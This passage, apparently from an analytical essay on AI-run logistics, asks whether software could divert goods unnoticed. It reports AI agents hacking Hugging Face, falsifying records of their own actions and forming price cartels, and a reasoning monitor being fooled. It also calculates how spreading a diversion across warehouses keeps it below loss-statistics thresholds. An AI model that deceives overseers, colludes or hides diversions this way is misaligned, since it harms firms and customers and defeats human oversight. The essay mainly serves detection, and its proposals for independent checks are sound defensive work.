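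The problems with monitoring are more relevant. OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but only on a small scale. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior in its incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because the reasoning led it to treat the incident as a simulation. A planner who relies on an agent's own account of an odd shipment could be similarly misled.

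### Why a redirection might go unnoticed

Most decisions get no review because there are too many of them. An Amazon vice president told Amazon Science that the company's systems optimize billions of plans for fulfilling customer orders every day. Checking a billion plans a day for ten seconds each would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The company can review only exceptions, and a redirection that resembles a normal shipment wouldn't be flagged as one.

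People who notice something wrong may not be able to act on it. According to BGR, managers at Amazon's warehouses complained that its staffing software failed to recognize urgency and pulled workers away from areas that needed them. If Amazon enforces the software's instructions, as it has reportedly planned, managers will also stop overriding them, and headquarters will lose the overrides that would alert it to a bad instruction.

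Investigating a single question about stock can also take Amazon hundreds of hours, so staff have a reason to accept a vague explanation. Workers see only the instruction on the screen. If several retailers use the same vendor, a manager who compares her stock with competitors' may find that theirs has shifted the same way and conclude that the market has changed.

Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will spread these conditions. They add that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and that companies will invest less in human skills they expect AI to replace. Losing those skills would make redirected goods harder to notice, because a retailer that stops training buyers will have fewer people who know that Bristol sells a lot of kettles in November.

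But Kulveit and colleagues worry less about concealment than that people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it, because companies that gained from AI would use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Target Canada's decision to open its stores despite known problems is a closer parallel than a hidden diversion would be. They also say that people still guide most economic activity and have handed only a small share of choices to algorithms, for tasks such as logistics.

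*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how records might stop protecting people. In its story, highly automated companies trade materials and construction work with one another and stop using banks, which are too slow. Auditors lose the paper trail and can't work out what the companies are doing. In another version, the banks automate as well and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business. The story is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. Firms today still leave a paper trail whenever they pay a supplier or a carrier, and that would have to change for the story to come true.

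### Why people might notice anyway

A shipment usually involves several companies, each with its own records. Northwest Quantum Nexus' *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* explains that Amazon and its suppliers each hold cost and capacity data that the other can't see. Software at Amazon therefore can't easily change what a supplier believes it shipped or is owed. A carrier has to accept the load and will want payment for it. Staff eventually count the stock, and customers complain when their orders don't arrive.

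This separation also makes planning more expensive, because each company optimizes only its own costs. Firms therefore have a reason to reduce it. Sharing forecasts would leave the check in place, but letting one system keep both companies' records would remove it.

Diverting goods past all these companies might require their AI systems to cooperate. Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that AI systems are unlikely to collude widely against people, especially across borders, and that checks and balances are likely to last. That is a reasonable argument against a worldwide conspiracy, but a diversion might need only two or three systems. The price cartels in Vending-Bench show that small-scale collusion is at least possible. Systems built on the same model could also make the same mistake without colluding.

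Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that a company won't let an AI system make important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. They also say that existing financial controls provide several layers of protection, and recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse what the systems do. Firms could reasonably let a system move goods from Bristol to Leeds without approval, since that is easy to reverse, but require approval for a sale, which is hard to reverse if the buyer disappears.

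However, earlier success offers less protection than it seems to. The ordering networks that failed after the simulated earthquake had worked in ordinary conditions. An agent that behaved well only while people were testing it would also pass their tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what people want, the income they produce should go to the people who own the capital. Those owners would have truthful AI advisers and a strong reason not to lose control. This is fairly convincing for misdirected goods, because their owner wants them back. The owner's self-interest gives less protection to customers whose orders the software delays, since the owner may profit from the delay.

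The same article predicts that people will deal with gradual problems as they emerge. A slow diversion gives staff more chances to catch it, but the drifting network shows that they also need a fixed baseline for comparison.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict and organized resistance. Examples from logistics partly support this criticism. Amazon's managers ignored software they considered wrong, and dockworkers won limits on automated cranes. But Amazon's reported plan to enforce the software's instructions shows that resistance can also lead a company to remove people's discretion.

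### How $50 million can disappear

Suppose a firm moves $100 billion of goods a year. Its unexplained loss averages $1.6 billion, in line with the retail shrink figure mentioned earlier, and typically varies by about $100 million from year to year. If software diverts $50 million of goods, the loss rises to about $1.65 billion. The increase is half the normal variation, so nobody looking at the total would have a reason to investigate.

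Now suppose the firm has 100 warehouses that each handle $1 billion, and that their losses vary independently. Independent variations partly cancel, so each warehouse's loss must typically vary by $10 million for the total to vary by $100 million (10 × √100 = 100). If all $50 million comes from one warehouse, it is 5% of that warehouse's flow and five times its normal variation.

Even that alarm might not come promptly. If staff count the stock every month and the diversion is steady, about $4.2 million of stock disappears each month from a warehouse where monthly losses normally vary by about $2.9 million. A firm that investigates only when the accumulated loss exceeds three times the normal variation over the same period would typically start in the fifth month, after losing about $21 million.

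The software could also spread the diversion over more warehouses:

| Warehouses used | Diverted from each per year | Compared with the warehouse's normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 5 times |
| 5 | $10 million | Equal |
| 25 | $2 million | One-fifth |
| 100 | $0.5 million | One-twentieth |

If the diversion is spread across 25 or more warehouses, it falls within normal variation at each site as well as in the total. Software can still hide only a limited amount this way. Taking $10 million from each of the firm's 100 warehouses would look unremarkable at each site but add $1 billion to the total loss, ten times its normal variation. In this example, a firm relying on loss statistics alone could miss perhaps $100 million a year.

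These figures cover only goods that go missing, so they wouldn't include kettles sitting in the wrong warehouse, purchases of the wrong product or longer waits for some customers than for others.

### Records that the software can't edit

A firm can detect diverted goods much better by checking individual shipments against independent records. At $40,000 a truckload, diverting $50 million of goods over a year takes 1,250 trucks, or about 24 a week. Each truck passes a gate, and each carrier sends a bill. If the firm matches those bills to paid customer orders, a diverted load without a genuine order stands out, no matter how many warehouses the software used to ship the goods.

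Random checks would also work. If staff chose 1% of all truckloads at random and called each recipient to confirm the order, they would on average reach a diverted load after about 100 diverted loads had left. That would take around four weeks and cost $4 million. If all the firm's goods travel in $40,000 loads, it ships 2.5 million loads a year, so staff would have to make 25,000 calls. At 15 minutes per call, that is work for three or four people.

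The staff have to draw their sample from the gate records or the carriers' bills, because the software could leave diverted loads off its own list. They also need phone numbers from a source the software can't edit. In the tequila theft, the evidence seemed to agree because the thieves had supplied all of it. Similarly, if one program keeps the order, the warehouse receipt and the invoice, a match between them is weak evidence that the goods went to the right place.

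Software could avoid checks on whole truckloads by arranging for small shortages. With the 2% tolerance described earlier, 40 kettles worth $800 could disappear from a truck without holding up the payment. Diverting $50 million of goods this way would require shortages on 62,500 trucks, and somebody would have to remove the kettles from each one. Counting every item on a small random sample of trucks would expose the pattern.

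For transfers between the firm's own sites, the caller has to ask whether Leeds needed the 400 kettles, not just whether they arrived.
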